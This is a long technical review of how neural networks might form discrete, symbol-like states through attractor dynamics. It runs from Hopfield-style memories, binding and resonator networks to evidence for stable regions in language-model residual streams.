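The bit patterns provided a test of whether the model chose descriptions in the right proportions. If each extra bit of lost information halves the probability, half of all runs should lose nothing. The best-fitting estimate of this share was 48% for familiar patterns and 62% for withheld ones. A VQ-VAE cannot pass this test because it always gives the same input the same code.

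### Pushing the state out of its basin

Nam and colleagues then tested whether the points were attractors, much as researchers had used light pulses to test the mouse's frontal cortex. They placed the state at the point for a sequence, pushed it in a random direction and let the model run. After a small push, the state usually came back. After a push above a critical size, it tended to settle in another basin, just as close to the point for a different sequence. A few runs escaped even after small pushes because the updates are noisy.

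In the image models, states that began at one sequence's point ended up closer to another sequence's point, even without a push. Nam and colleagues suspected that sequences with similar meanings share a basin, with at most a shallow dip at each point. They decoded colour, shape, size and position from the two points and found that the features were strongly correlated.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, since two nearby points in a continuous space often decode to similar features whether or not they share a basin. The state also moved from one to the other unaided, which is stronger evidence. Synonyms are expected because the tokens allow 4.5 million descriptions, while the images have only 2,016 combinations of colour, shape, size and position.

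The tokens therefore don't correspond one-to-one with stable states. A basin is the better candidate for a concept, and the sequences inside it are different names for that concept. Counting sequences would greatly overestimate how many separate items the model can hold.

### Where the structure comes from

After training, the state settles without the tokens, so the dynamics alone can turn a graded input into one of many discrete outcomes, which is an advance on a lookup table. But the training relied on explicit token sequences throughout, and these sequences determined where the attractors formed and how the attractors related to one another. Nam and colleagues say that without the sequences, attractor dynamics would favour discrete representations that "need not have additional compositional structure". They suggest that spoken language might serve the same role for people, since its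 sounds are already distinct, and they regard learning without explicit tokens as the next problem to solve.

The 2023 result was unfavourable, and there is still little evidence about what the attractors themselves contribute. The 2024 comparisons don't include a version without settling, so the better results on withheld images could come from the attractors, the new reward or the way the flow network samples descriptions.

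The model also falls short of Yang's requirement that symbols combine by rules. Its tokens form an unordered set, so no token can fill different positions in a structure. The model also never has to track which colour belongs to which shape (binding), because each image contains only one shape. The fifth test, whether later processing uses the state as the same item, also remains open. Nam and colleagues trained decoders to recover features from the final states, but no further task depended on those states.

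Ordinary training can produce compositional codes without a codebook or deliberately trained attractors. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained ten recurrent networks to reverse lists of letters. They approximated each network's internal code with a formula that combines a vector for each letter with a vector for its position and sums the results. When they replaced the code with this approximation, the network's behaviour hardly changed. Their method does not require the codes to be stable states, so a network can have reusable parts whether or not it has attractors.

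### Making a state gradually more discrete

Paul Smolensky proposed that formula in 1990, and it is also the starting point for gradient symbolic computation, in which the designer fixes the discrete states in advance and the network moves towards them during each computation. Each structure is a set of symbols in positions. Multiplying every number in a symbol's vector by every number in its position's vector gives a representation of that pair, and the sum of these over all positions represents the structure. With 26 letters and five positions, there are about 12 million possible structures, and the points that represent them form a grid.

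Tupper, Smolensky and Cho (2018), in *Discrete symbolic optimization and Boltzmann sampling by continuous neural dynamics*, work with Harmony, which is energy with its sign reversed, so the network climbs instead of descending. The first part of it, H, measures how well a structure fits a grammar or another set of constraints. The second part, Q, penalises states that are off the grid. For a single position in which symbol f has activity y_f,

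Q = −½[(Σ y_f² − 1)² + Σ y_f²(1 − y_f)²]

This is zero only when one symbol has an activity of 1 and the rest have 0. The network maximises H + qQ, where q sets how strongly the network favours discrete states.

Suppose there are two symbols and H = 0.5y₁ + 0.4y₂, so the first fits slightly better. At q = 1, neither symbol is stable on its own. Even if the network starts exactly at one of them, it ends at about (0.88, 0.74), a blend in which both are strongly active. At q = 20, there are stable states near the symbols, at about (1.00, 0.02) and (0.03, 1.00). If q rises slowly from 1 to 20, the state moves from the blend to the first symbol, which is the better fit.

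When many positions constrain one another, the network can get stuck at a poor structure, because at high q almost every grid point has a stable state beside it. Tupper and colleagues therefore add noise and reduce it over time. They proved that some schedule for q and the noise brings the network close to the best structure with a probability as near to 1 as desired, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the search is quick.

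Gradient symbolic computation gets its compositional structure from the grid, so it doesn't need to learn that structure from examples. But someone has to choose the symbols, the positions and their vectors, and the paper doesn't address how the weights could be learned. The designer of one of Zemel and Mozer's attractor networks has to make a similar choice. Nam and colleagues' model has to learn what its symbols mean, which is harder, so its guarantees are weaker.

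### Dynamic fields

Dynamic field theory, which Gregor Schöner and his co-workers developed, doesn't begin with a list of symbols at all. It begins with a continuous quantity, such as a colour or the position of the tongue, and a population of neurons spread along it. *PyPhonPlan* (2026), a program for simulating how people plan speech sounds, uses the standard equation:

τ du(x)/dt = −u(x) + h + s(x) + ∫ k(x − x′) g(u(x′)) dx′ + noise

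Here u(x) is the activity at value x, h is a negative resting level, s(x) is the input and τ sets how fast activity changes. The function g lets only places that are active enough influence the others. The kernel k usually makes nearby places excite one another and more distant ones inhibit one another, so activity can form a localised peak.

A single place with self-excitation c switches on much as the self-exciting unit does. Let h = −5, and let the feedback be c when the activity u is above 0 and 0 otherwise. As the input s rises from zero, u stays below threshold until s reaches 5 and then jumps. With c = 4, the place stays on until s falls to 1. With c = 8, it stays on at u = 3 even after the input is removed. *Contextual modulation of language comprehension in a dynamic neural model* (2024) uses such sudden switches to reconcile the apparent discreteness of word meanings with evidence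 that they vary continuously.

A peak either exists or doesn't, and when two inputs compete, inhibition can leave only one peak. But a peak can form at any value of x, and if the kernel is the same everywhere, a peak that outlasts its input can rest anywhere along the line, which makes it a continuous attractor. To get symbols, the theory treats regions of the feature space as categories, so every peak in the "red" region counts as red. This requires either that whatever reads the field treat all the peaks in a region alike, or that learned connections make some positions more stable than others. *Implementing Turing Machines in Dynamic Field Architectures* (2012) shows that fields can in principle carry out any symbolic computation.

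### Work since 2024

Hardly anyone seems to have extended Nam and colleagues' model directly. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (Pellegrino and Chadwick, 2025) cites it but studies how networks stretch and compress their state space. In one example, a small feedforward network learned to sort angles into two halves of a circle. It stretched the space around the boundaries, so that a slight change of angle there caused a large change in activity. Stretching can make a graded code nearly categorical without any basins of attraction.

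Other recent models share parts of this design. *Train Stochastic Non Linear Coupled ODEs to Classify and Generate* (2025) also encodes an image and lets a noisy state settle, but the designer sets one attractor for each class beforehand, so the model learns to reach the right attractor without having to invent the categories. *Rate-Coding Bundle Memory* (2026) describes a set of continuous equations that behaves like a symbolic memory with read and write operations. When a feature belongs to a stored item, the system settles into that item's attractor and retrieves its other features. When a set of features is new, no existing attractor fits, so the system forms a new one, whereas Hopfield's network could at best signal that a cue was unfamiliar.

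For actions, making attractors too strong can hurt performance. *Ghost Attractor Networks* (2026) describes a robot controller whose internal state moves towards a learned basin before the controller chooses its next movements. Swapping in the settled state from a different task increased the error in those movements 74-fold across 90 pairs of tasks, which shows that the controller was using the state. Yet training that pushed the states of different tasks further apart lowered the robot's success rate by 7 percentage points, and training that pulled states harder towards their attractors lowered it by 16 points. The same phase of a movement recurs in different tasks, and the stronger pull mixed up the tasks' states. A version that confined the attractor to 16 dimensions and left another 48 free to vary had the lowest error on recorded data, but the robot's success rate was still 4 points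 lower than with the original shallow basins.

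## Representing several objects at once and moving between states

A network at an attractor represents one whole pattern, but a scene usually contains several objects, and a plan contains several actions in a particular order. If every scene needed its own attractor, a network could recognise only the scenes it had already stored.

### Which colour belongs to which shape

Suppose four units stand for red, blue, square and circle. A red square is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue circle is (0, 1, 0, 1), so they add up to (1, 1, 1, 1). A blue square and a red circle are (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), which add up to the same vector. The sum shows which features are present but not which ones belong to the same object. Keeping track of that is the binding problem, which Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) survey in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*.

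A designer could give every combination its own random pattern. Adding the patterns for "red square" and "blue circle" would then preserve which colour goes with which shape, but ten colours and ten shapes would need 100 patterns instead of 20. Greff and colleagues also argue that a network can't easily compare objects when it represents each one in a different format.

They distinguish two needs. The first is a format that keeps the features of different objects apart, describes all objects in the same terms and can represent new combinations. The second is dynamics that keep each object's representation stable, correct small errors in it and preserve it while the object is out of sight. Attractors meet only the second need, because a network can settle at (1, 1, 1, 1) even after the information about which features belong together has been lost.

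### Competing interpretations and new combinations

The Necker cube is a line drawing that people can see as a cube in either of two orientations, but never both at once. Greff and colleagues use a variant with three interpretations and treat each one as an attractor of dynamics that depend on the drawing. Feedback from elsewhere in the system, such as information about the current task, can push the state into another attractor's basin. Changing the drawing can move the attractors, and a bifurcation can add or remove an interpretation.

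People also divide whole scenes in competing ways. A stack of chairs is one object to someone carrying it and several to someone counting the chairs. A viewer can see many objects from one division at once, but not objects from two incompatible divisions. An attractor could therefore represent a whole way of dividing a scene, and settling into it would stop the network from mixing two divisions. The network would still need a way to distinguish the objects within the chosen division.

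Greff and colleagues also suggest that unintended attractors may be useful when they correspond to new combinations of features. The mixture states of an ordinary Hopfield network seldom do, because a majority vote among three unrelated patterns is rarely meaningful. The idea works better if the patterns have separate parts. Suppose half the units represent colour and half represent shape, all the patterns are orthogonal within each half, and the network stores a red square and a blue circle. We then multiply every weight between the two halves by a factor g.

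At the stored red square, every unit has an input of size ½(1 + g). At an unstored red circle, the colour units receive ½(red + g × blue). This input has the right sign, but its size is only ½(1 − g) in units where red and blue differ. In the ordinary network, g is 1 and this margin is zero, so even slight crosstalk can make the new combination unstable. At g = 0.5 the margin is 0.25, compared with 0.75 for a stored object, and at g = 0 all four combinations are equally stable. Connections between the parts therefore help the network complete stored objects but make new combinations less stable.

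### Modules and slots

When g is 0, the two halves are separate attractor networks, or modules. If k modules have n states each, together they have n^k joint states but store only k × n patterns. Three modules with ten states each give 1,000 combinations from 30 patterns. At the usual load limit of 0.138 patterns per unit, a module needs about 73 units to store ten patterns, so three modules need about 220. A single network that stored the 1,000 combinations as separate random patterns would need about 7,250 units.

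The modules can hold only one combination at a time, because a colour module that has settled on red can't also hold blue. A second object needs a second set of modules. Greff and colleagues call a separate place for each object a slot, and point out that a few slots may be enough, since estimates of human working memory range from about three to nine items.

A network with slots needs a way to decide which object goes in which slot. If the slots are identical, something has to stop two of them from representing the same object. Assigning slots by location makes the choice easy, but an object then changes slots when it moves. Assigning them by category prevents the network from representing two objects of the same category at once. Later processing also has to treat a red square as the same kind of thing whichever slot it is in. A computer program can copy the same weights into every slot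 so that "red" has the same code in each, but a brain has no obvious way to do that.

### Binding by multiplication

Vector symbolic architectures represent symbols as long random vectors and combine them by simple arithmetic. *Vector Symbolic Finite State Machines in Attractor Neural Networks* (Cotteret, Greatorex and colleagues, 2022) uses vectors of +1s and −1s and binds two of them by multiplying them position by position. The product resembles neither factor, but multiplying it by one factor gives back the other, because (+1)² and (−1)² both equal 1.

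Eight positions are enough for an example. "Red" and "blue" below are the two patterns from the earlier eight-unit Hopfield network.

| Vector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Blue | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| Square | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| Circle | + | + | − | + | + | − | + | − |
| Red × square | + | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
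| Blue × circle | + | − | − | − | + | + | + | + |
| Scene: sum of the two products | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Scene × square | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

A blue square and a red circle would give a different sum, (2, 0, −2, 2, 0, 0, −2, 2), so the scene vector preserves the pairing of color and shape.

Multiplying the scene by "square" gives the square's colour, red, plus a leftover term, blue × circle × square. This result has an overlap of 1.25 with red and 0.25 with blue. The eight-unit Hopfield network can serve as a clean-up memory, which takes a noisy vector like this one and returns the nearest stored item. If the last row of the table sets the network's starting state, every unit's input has the same sign as that unit's value in "red", so the network settles into "red". Multiplying the scene by "circle" instead gives an overlap of 0.25 with red and 1.25 with blue,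 so the answer is blue.

In this scheme, the attractors represent the parts of the scene. The scene vector is a temporary sum that need not be stable. The network turns the answer to each question into a discrete item by settling into an attractor. Longer vectors can hold more objects. With M objects and vectors with N positions, the leftover terms have a typical size of √((M − 1)/N), compared with a signal of 1. For ten objects and 1,000 positions, that size is about 0.1.

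If the scene contains a red square and a red circle, multiplying the scene vector by "red" gives square plus circle, and a memory that settles on one attractor returns only one of them. The scene vector also has to persist across queries, and one solution is to make it an attractor too. *Long Sequence Hopfield Memory* (Chaudhry, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2023) describes a model by Julia Steinberg and Haim Sompolinsky that binds each item to its place in a sequence and stores the whole sequence as a single attractor. The model has the same capacity limits as any Hopfield network.

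Such a structure is awkward to edit. *Compositional Memory in Attractor Neural Networks with One-Step Learning* (Davis, Katz and colleagues, 2021) points out that adding one leaf to a tree changes the vector of every larger structure that contains it, so the system has to rebuild them all.

### Resonator networks

Finding the square's colour was easy because the shape was known. If a system has only the product red × square and neither factor, it may have to try every colour-shape pair. Two factors with 100 options each give 10,000 pairs, as *Integer Factorization with Compositional Distributed Representations* (2022) notes. *Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures* (2020) proposed a recurrent network that searches the pairs in parallel.

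1. Each factor has its own module, which starts with the sum of all its options.
2. Each module multiplies the product by the other modules' current guesses. If those guesses are roughly right, they cancel, leaving a noisy version of the module's own factor.
3. The module cleans up the result with its stored options.
4. All the modules repeat steps 2 and 3 until their guesses stop changing.

For three factors, *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025) writes the update of the first guess as

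x̂(t) = g(XXᵀ(s ⊙ ŷ(t−1) ⊙ ẑ(t−1)))

where s is the product, ⊙ is multiplication position by position, the columns of X are the options for the first factor, and g is a threshold. Apart from scale and self-connections, XXᵀ is the Hebbian weight matrix of a Hopfield network that stores those options.

In the eight-position example, the shape module starts at square + circle. Multiplying red × square by this sum gives red plus a leftover term. The result has an overlap of 1.25 with red and 0.25 with blue, so the colour module reaches red in one update. With 100 shapes, the 99 wrong ones would all add crosstalk. According to *Cellular Automata Can Reduce Memory Requirements of Collective-State Computing* (2020), a resonator network at first seems to move at random because this crosstalk dominates its estimates.

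*Coupled Inference in Diffusion Models for Semantic Decomposition* (2026) describes the whole system as several coupled Hopfield networks. The correct set of factors is a fixed point as long as no module is over capacity, but the network may not reach it because each module's input changes as the other modules update their estimates. *Resonator Networks outperform optimization methods at solving high-dimensional vector factorization* (2019) found that one version is always stable at the correct answer, while another is less stable than an ordinary Hopfield network because noise spreads between modules. Even so, resonator networks could solve much larger problems than the alternatives.

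The search for factors can fail in practice, so a designer has to plan for that. *Robot Arm Control via Cognitive Map Learners* (2026) restarts the search if a module has not converged after 50 rounds, or if the proposed factors don't reproduce the product closely enough. Each restart replaces some of the guesses with random vectors. When a modern Hopfield network did the factoring instead, it jumped from one solution to another without converging.

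When a resonator network succeeds, it separates its input into factors by settling into a state that contains a discrete choice for each one. But the designer has to supply the options for each factor, and the input has to be a product of those options. A photograph isn't such a product, so another network would have to learn to encode it as one.

### Stored sequences

A plan also needs its states in the right order. The simplest method uses asymmetric weights, with which Hopfield managed sequences of no more than four states. Chaudhry and colleagues analyse the standard rule,

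J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i^(μ+1) ξ_j^μ

When the network is in pattern μ, these weights give each unit an input whose sign matches that unit's state in pattern μ + 1. All units update together, so the network moves to the next pattern at every time step, without any other trigger. The patterns are not attractors, because the network never stays in one.

Crosstalk limits the length of the sequence. A network of N units can recall every step perfectly only if the sequence has at most about N/(4 ln N) patterns, or 36 for 1,000 units. This is the same limit as for perfect recall of separate patterns in a Hopfield network. Chaudhry and colleagues raise the limit by applying a sharper function to each overlap, as dense associative memories do. If the network squares the overlaps, their formula gives about 8,000 patterns for 1,000 units. If it uses an exponential function, the maximum length can grow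 exponentially with N.

These figures assume random patterns and can greatly overstate capacity for other data, as a test on video showed. The test used networks of 784 units to store a sequence of 200,000 frames showing handwritten digits drifting across one another. Networks that raised the overlaps to a power could not recall any part of any frame until the power reached about 50, although the sequence was well within their capacity according to the formula for random patterns. The exponential version recalled the sequence perfectly.

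A network can pause at each pattern by combining fast and slow connections. The fast ones are symmetric and hold the current pattern, as in a Hopfield network. The slow ones are asymmetric and respond to an average of the network's recent states, pushing it towards the pattern that follows the one the average reflects. Just after a move, the average still reflects the previous pattern, so the push supports the new one. Once the average reflects the new pattern, the slow connections push the network to the next. If they are too weak, the network stays where it is, and if they are too strong, it moves on before it has settled. Sompolinsky and Ido Kanter estimated from simulations that such a network can hold sequences of about 0.1N patterns.

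Chaudhry and colleagues tried to store 40 patterns in 100 units, four times that estimate, with a five-step pause at each one. The original version failed completely. Squaring the overlaps produced the right order but the wrong timing, and raising them to the tenth power got both right.

### Finite-state machines in the weights

A stored sequence always continues in the same way, whereas the next state of a finite-state machine also depends on the input. Cotteret and colleagues developed a method for building any such machine into a Hopfield network without training. In one of their examples, a family tree of Greek gods, the input "overthrown by" should take the network from Uranus to Kronos, but from Kronos to Zeus.

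Each state of the machine is a random pattern stored as an attractor, and each input is another random vector, s. Applying the input silences every unit where s is −1, which is about half of them. To make the input move the network from pattern x to pattern y, one adds to the weights a term that works, in simplified form, like

(1/N)(y − x)(x ⊙ s)ᵀ

This term's strength depends on the match between x ⊙ s and the current activity. When the network is at x with no input, the match is the sum of the entries of s, which nearly cancel, so the term has almost no effect. When the input silences the units where s is −1, only positive contributions remain and the match rises to about N/2. The term then contributes ½(y − x). The ordinary Hebbian weights contribute ½x, because half the units are silent, so the total is ½y and the network moves to y. If the state or input is different, the match stays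 near zero, so the other stored moves don't interfere much.

The actual design splits each move into two steps. A first input takes the network from x to an intermediate attractor, and a second takes it on to y. Without the intermediate attractor, an input that lasted too long could carry the network through several moves. The input "father is", for example, could take it past the father to the grandfather.

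Cotteret and colleagues built the family tree, with 8 states and 16 moves, into a network of 10,000 units. The network followed the correct path and stayed in its current state when an input didn't match any move from that state. It still worked when they set 98% of the weights to zero, and when only a random tenth of the units updated at each step.

Moves use up more capacity than states. In the simulations, a network worked about half the time at the boundary

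N_Z + 2.2N_E = 0.10N

where N_Z is the number of states and N_E is the number of moves. If the two are equal, the limit is about 0.029N of each, or 290 states and 290 moves for 10,000 units. Useful machines often have many more moves than states. If each state had to respond to 20 different inputs, the same boundary would allow only about 22 states, although the simulations gave every move its own input, which is the hardest case. When few units were active at a time, the limit rose roughly as N^1.90.

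*Distributed Representations Enable Robust Multi-Timescale Symbolic Computation in Neuromorphic Hardware* (Cotteret, Greatorex and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that uses simulated spiking neurons to find the remainder when a number is divided by 23. The network has 23 states, one for each remainder, and reads the number in binary, digit by digit. If it is in state n and reads a 0, it moves to the remainder of 2n. If it reads a 1, it moves to the remainder of 2n + 1. For 68, which is 1000100 in binary, the network passes through states 1, 2, 4, 8, 17 and 11 and stops at 22, the correct answer. It also ran on Intel's Loihi 2 chip, and a simulated machine with 300 states worked.

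This network does well on the fifth test for discreteness, which is whether later processing treats a state as the same item each time. The state for 17 has the same effect on the next step whichever digits led to it, and small errors in the activity don't carry over into the calculation. However, the designers chose every state and transition, so the network shows that attractors can work as symbols, but not that a network would learn to use them this way.

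### Lists, trees and plans

Davis and colleagues deal with the main objection differently. In the working memory they designed, only one memory state is active at a time. The rest of a structure remains stored in the connections, and the network visits the structure's parts one after another. The network can move from one state to any of several others, and a context signal selects among these moves by silencing some units.

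In the smallest example, four units store three patterns: (+, −, +, −), (+, +, −, −) and (−, +, −, +). When the network starts in the first pattern, one context leaves only units 1 and 2 active. The weights for moves change these two from (+, −) to (+, +), the first half of the second pattern. The context signal then ends, and ordinary Hopfield dynamics fill in the other half. Another context leaves only units 3 and 4 active and leads to the third pattern in the same way. In larger networks, the contexts can be random and can overlap.

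A list is a chain of memory states whose transitions share one context. The last state leads back to itself, which marks the end. In "the dog chased the cat", the two occurrences of "the" are different memory states that both point to the same word pattern in another part of the network, so the network can repeat an item without confusing its positions. A tree is a list whose elements can themselves be lists. Changing a structure means changing some of its connections but not its activity patterns, so this memory avoids the rebuilding problem of bound vectors. The weights change in a single learning step, and one version of the learning rule also erases the old association.

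Davis and colleagues used the memory to plan repairs on a mechanical unit. The network looked up "open door", an action that depended on the type of door, so it checked the type and retrieved the matching list of smaller actions. It repeated this until only basic actions remained.

A separate part of the network, the controller, triggers each move by opening and closing connections in a fixed order. It supplies the context, starts the move and then lets the memory settle, so much of the ability to follow rules lies outside the attractors. If no move exists for a given state and context, the network still ends up in some state, but the result is undefined. The solution is to store an extra move from each valid answer back to itself and test for it after every lookup.

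### Moves that the network triggers itself

In *Memory Flows* (November 2026), Betteti, Martin and colleagues described a network that moves between stored patterns without a controller or a fixed clock. It extends their earlier model, in which an outside input sets the strength of each pattern. In the new network, a slow internal variable sets each strength. While the network is at one pattern, that pattern's strength decays and its successor's grows. Eventually the current pattern becomes unstable, and the network moves quickly to the next one.

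They worked out one case in full, with orthogonal patterns and the activation function x/(1 + |x|). If the current pattern has strength Z when the network arrives, its strength at time t is Ze^(−t). The successor's strength z starts at zero and follows

dz/dt = −z + κ(1 − 1/(Ze^(−t)))

where the gain κ sets how strongly the active pattern drives its successor. The current pattern loses its stability when the successor's strength reaches the square of its own. With κ = 15, the process can repeat indefinitely at Z ≈ 6.78. By t ≈ 0.96, the current pattern's strength has fallen to 2.60 and its successor's has reached 6.78, so the next move starts under the same conditions as the last.

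For the cycle to repeat, the successor has to arrive with the strength that its predecessor had. If X = e^t at the moment of the move, this requires Z = X² and

1/κ = (X − 1)²(2X + 1)/(2X⁵)

The right-hand side is never larger than about 0.0785, so there is no solution unless κ is at least 12.74. For smaller κ, each pattern is weaker than the one before, and the activity eventually dies out. Even at κ = 15, the sequence dies out if the first pattern starts with a strength below about 2.3.

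The threshold is less sharp when the patterns are random. In simulations with 256 units, crosstalk let small moves continue below the critical gain, and the time between moves varied. Similar patterns caused more serious problems. Reliability fell sharply when their typical overlap reached about 0.16, and no sequence succeeded above 0.25.

The model's capacity is unknown. The network cycled reliably through five patterns even when it stored far more patterns than it had units, because the unused patterns had almost no strength and so caused little crosstalk. Betteti and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the network could retrieve all the stored patterns.

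The theory also allows each pattern only one successor. When they gave a pattern two equally weighted successors in a simulation without noise, the network chose the one that happened to overlap more with the current pattern in all 45 cases where the overlaps differed. Outside input can bias the choice, as they illustrate with a train driver changing lines on a simplified Tokyo subway map, but they leave a theory of how to steer such a network to future work.

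## Whether language models have such states

Most large language models are transformers, and every layer of a transformer contains an operation very close to the softmax Hopfield update. A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer reads these vectors and adds to them in two steps. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the latest token's vector determines the probabilities for the next token.

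### Attention as one step of recall

An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares the latest token's query with all the keys, turns the resulting scores into weights with softmax, and averages the values using those weights. Ramsauer and colleagues showed that this is one update of their network, where the query is the current state, the keys are the stored patterns, and the inverse temperature β is 1/√d, with d the number of entries in a key. The correspondence is exact if the values are the same vectors as the keys.

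The stored patterns come from the text that the model is reading, so they change with each new text. With d = 64, β is only 0.125, but attention can still concentrate on one key if the key vectors are long. When a key's entries have a typical size of 1, its dot product with an identical query is about 64, which β scales to 8. That key then gets about as much weight as 1,800 random keys combined. In trained transformers, Ramsauer and colleagues found that attention in the first layers mostly averages over all the tokens, while higher layers tend to average over smaller groups.

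A Hopfield network settles because it repeats the same update, and a transformer differs in several ways that affect settling. A transformer computes values and keys with different weights, so the attention output need not resemble any key. Suppose two tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each has the other's key as its value. With β = 20, repeating the attention update moves the state from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and back indefinitely. If the values equalled the keys, the state would stay at (1, 0). A transformer also adds the attention output to the residual stream instead of replacing the state with it, and the next layer has different weights.

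In *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026) showed that attention is exactly one step down an energy function if the key and value weights are equal and the query and output weights are equal. A similar condition applies to the feed-forward network. They trained models of about a hundred million parameters with these restrictions. Restricted attention predicted text almost as well as ordinary attention, though it had half as many parameters. Taking two steps in each layer instead of one helped consistently, but taking three or more did not, probably because training through many steps is difficult.

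Ordinary language models do not have these restrictions. Even in models that do, each layer has its own energy function, so the state takes a step or two under one function and then moves to another. The attention energy also lacks the ½|x|² term that keeps the state of a softmax Hopfield network finite. This energy has no minimum, and without normalisation repeated steps would push the state outwards forever.

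### Layers, tokens and loops

The identity therefore does not show that a language model has attractors. It leaves the question open for three processes: a vector's passage through the layers, token-by-token generation, and, in some models, repeated passes through the same layers.

A vector passes through each layer of a language model once, and each layer applies a different update rule. A state that one layer leaves unchanged may be moved by the next, so there is no fixed point in the usual sense. Nearby vectors could still converge as they pass through the layers, but something like a discrete attractor also requires vectors on the other side of a boundary to end up elsewhere. If every layer instead reduced all differences by a tenth, 32 layers would reduce them to about 3% of their original size, and the model would lose the information that distinguishes one input from another.

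Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, define a basin as a set of states that lead to the same output, and state that this is not an attractor basin in the strict sense. In a trained GPT-style model, they blocked the information that attention brings in from other tokens, from a chosen layer onward. Starting the block at a later layer generally changed the predictions less, though the effect varied considerably between tokens. The model may have settled into a basin by then, or it may only have finished collecting the information required for the prediction from the context.

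Generation is closer to an ordinary recurrent network because the model uses the same weights for every new token. Its state includes the whole text so far, which remains available as input. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) made tiny changes to a prompt's input vectors and had the model always choose the most probable token. The original and altered runs usually produced the same tokens at first, and the difference between their internal states sometimes shrank. Once the runs produced different tokens, they quickly separated. Choosing a token rounds off small differences much as a codebook lookup does, so two runs can produce identical text without any attractor. In these runs, the internal states still differed while the texts matched.

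A model that repeats the same layers is a recurrent network, so all the earlier tests apply to it directly. The Equilibrium Reasoners that settled on solutions to Sudoku puzzles are an example. Most language models don't repeat their layers, and the claims below are about models that don't.

### Regions where small changes hardly matter

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues looked for boundaries between groups of internal states. In one test they used two prompts that differed only in the last word, "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They recorded the last token's vector after the first layer for each prompt. They then ran the model with blends of the two vectors, going from one to the other in small steps, and measured how far the vector after the last layer moved.

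The final vector hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The same thing happened on average for 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from books. The jump became sharper with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and with training. In untrained models the change was nearly linear.

Pairs with similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", also gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues infer that both members of such a pair lie in the same stable region. That is plausible, but they divided each curve by its own total change, so a straight line does not by itself show that the output changed little.

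A sharp switch at a boundary is one of the five tests for discreteness, and these models do well on it. But a system with no dynamics can do equally well. For example, the function tanh(20x) is flat, then steep, then flat again, yet it has no state that returns to an attractor after a disturbance. The best reply to this objection is that Janiak and colleagues measured the whole final vector, not just the word it predicts, and found that different starting vectors in a flat stretch end close together. Those vectors could still differ in the middle layers, though, and these differences could affect later text because later tokens attend to keys and values computed in those layers.

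Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, extended this work to six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated the vector after an early layer towards a chosen direction, without changing its length, and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. The rotation had little effect until the angle reached the edge of a plateau. Gemma-2-9B was one of the models with plateaus, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their pattern. The exception may therefore depend on the model version or the method.

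The new question was whether the plateaus treat some directions differently from others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found directions for concepts such as gender and wealth by comparing matched prompts, for example "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then pushed along two such directions at once. If u and v are the sizes of the two parts of the push at the plateau's edge, and u₀ and v₀ are the sizes needed along each direction alone, the results fit

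(u/u₀)^p + (v/v₀)^p = 1

If p is 2, no direction is special. If p is higher, a push that mixes directions has to be larger than a push along one direction to break the plateau. p was about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random directions and the main axes of variation in the data. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be about 5% larger than a push along either one. The effect is small, but it appeared in all six models.

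Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain this result as error correction. If a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, the features interfere with one another, and the model must suppress the interference without suppressing the features. A Hopfield network has the same problem with crosstalk and solves it by settling into an attractor, but a single layer of units that ignore weak inputs and respond to strong ones could also suppress the interference. The result is therefore good evidence that the models correct errors, but much weaker evidence that they use attractors to do so.

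*Return to the original path* would be more direct evidence, and *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports a test of it. The researchers added a vector to the residual stream and compared the disturbed stream with that of an undisturbed run at each later layer. The cosine similarity between the two streams, which is 1 when they point the same way, rose back towards 1. The part of the difference along the added vector decayed exponentially.

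The rise in similarity is ambiguous because residual streams tend to get longer as layers add to them. If a vector has length 10 and a disturbance of length 5 is added at right angles to it, the similarity between the original and disturbed vectors is 0.89. If the original vector then grows to length 50 while the disturbance stays the same, the similarity rises to 0.995. Growth cannot explain the decay along the added vector, so later layers must have acted on the disturbance. They may have removed it or converted it into a difference in other directions, and telling which would require measuring the length of the whole difference.

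Jaca and colleagues measured the whole difference that resulted from very small changes to one token's input vector. It grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. They found this in models with 1.5 billion and 3.8 billion parameters. The growth is consistent with the plateaus, which are flat only compared with the jump at their edge. But it means that the early layers don't pull these vectors back together, as a basin would.

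### Clusters of prompts about one concept

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) found that prompts about the same subject can converge as they pass through a model's layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, "Who is Gandalf the Grey?" and a question about Mount Doom share almost no words but produce nearly the same vector at layer 24. Prompts about Harry Potter, Narnia and Star Wars form their own clusters at that layer. Books cluster at layer 18, programming languages at layer 19 and natural languages at layer 27.

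The clusters are meaningful. Chytas and Singh averaged the vectors for each fictional world and looked up which words scored highest for each average. The words for Harry Potter included "Hogwarts" and the pound sign. Those for *The Lord of the Rings* included "Tolkien" and "Auckland", a city in New Zealand, where the films were shot.

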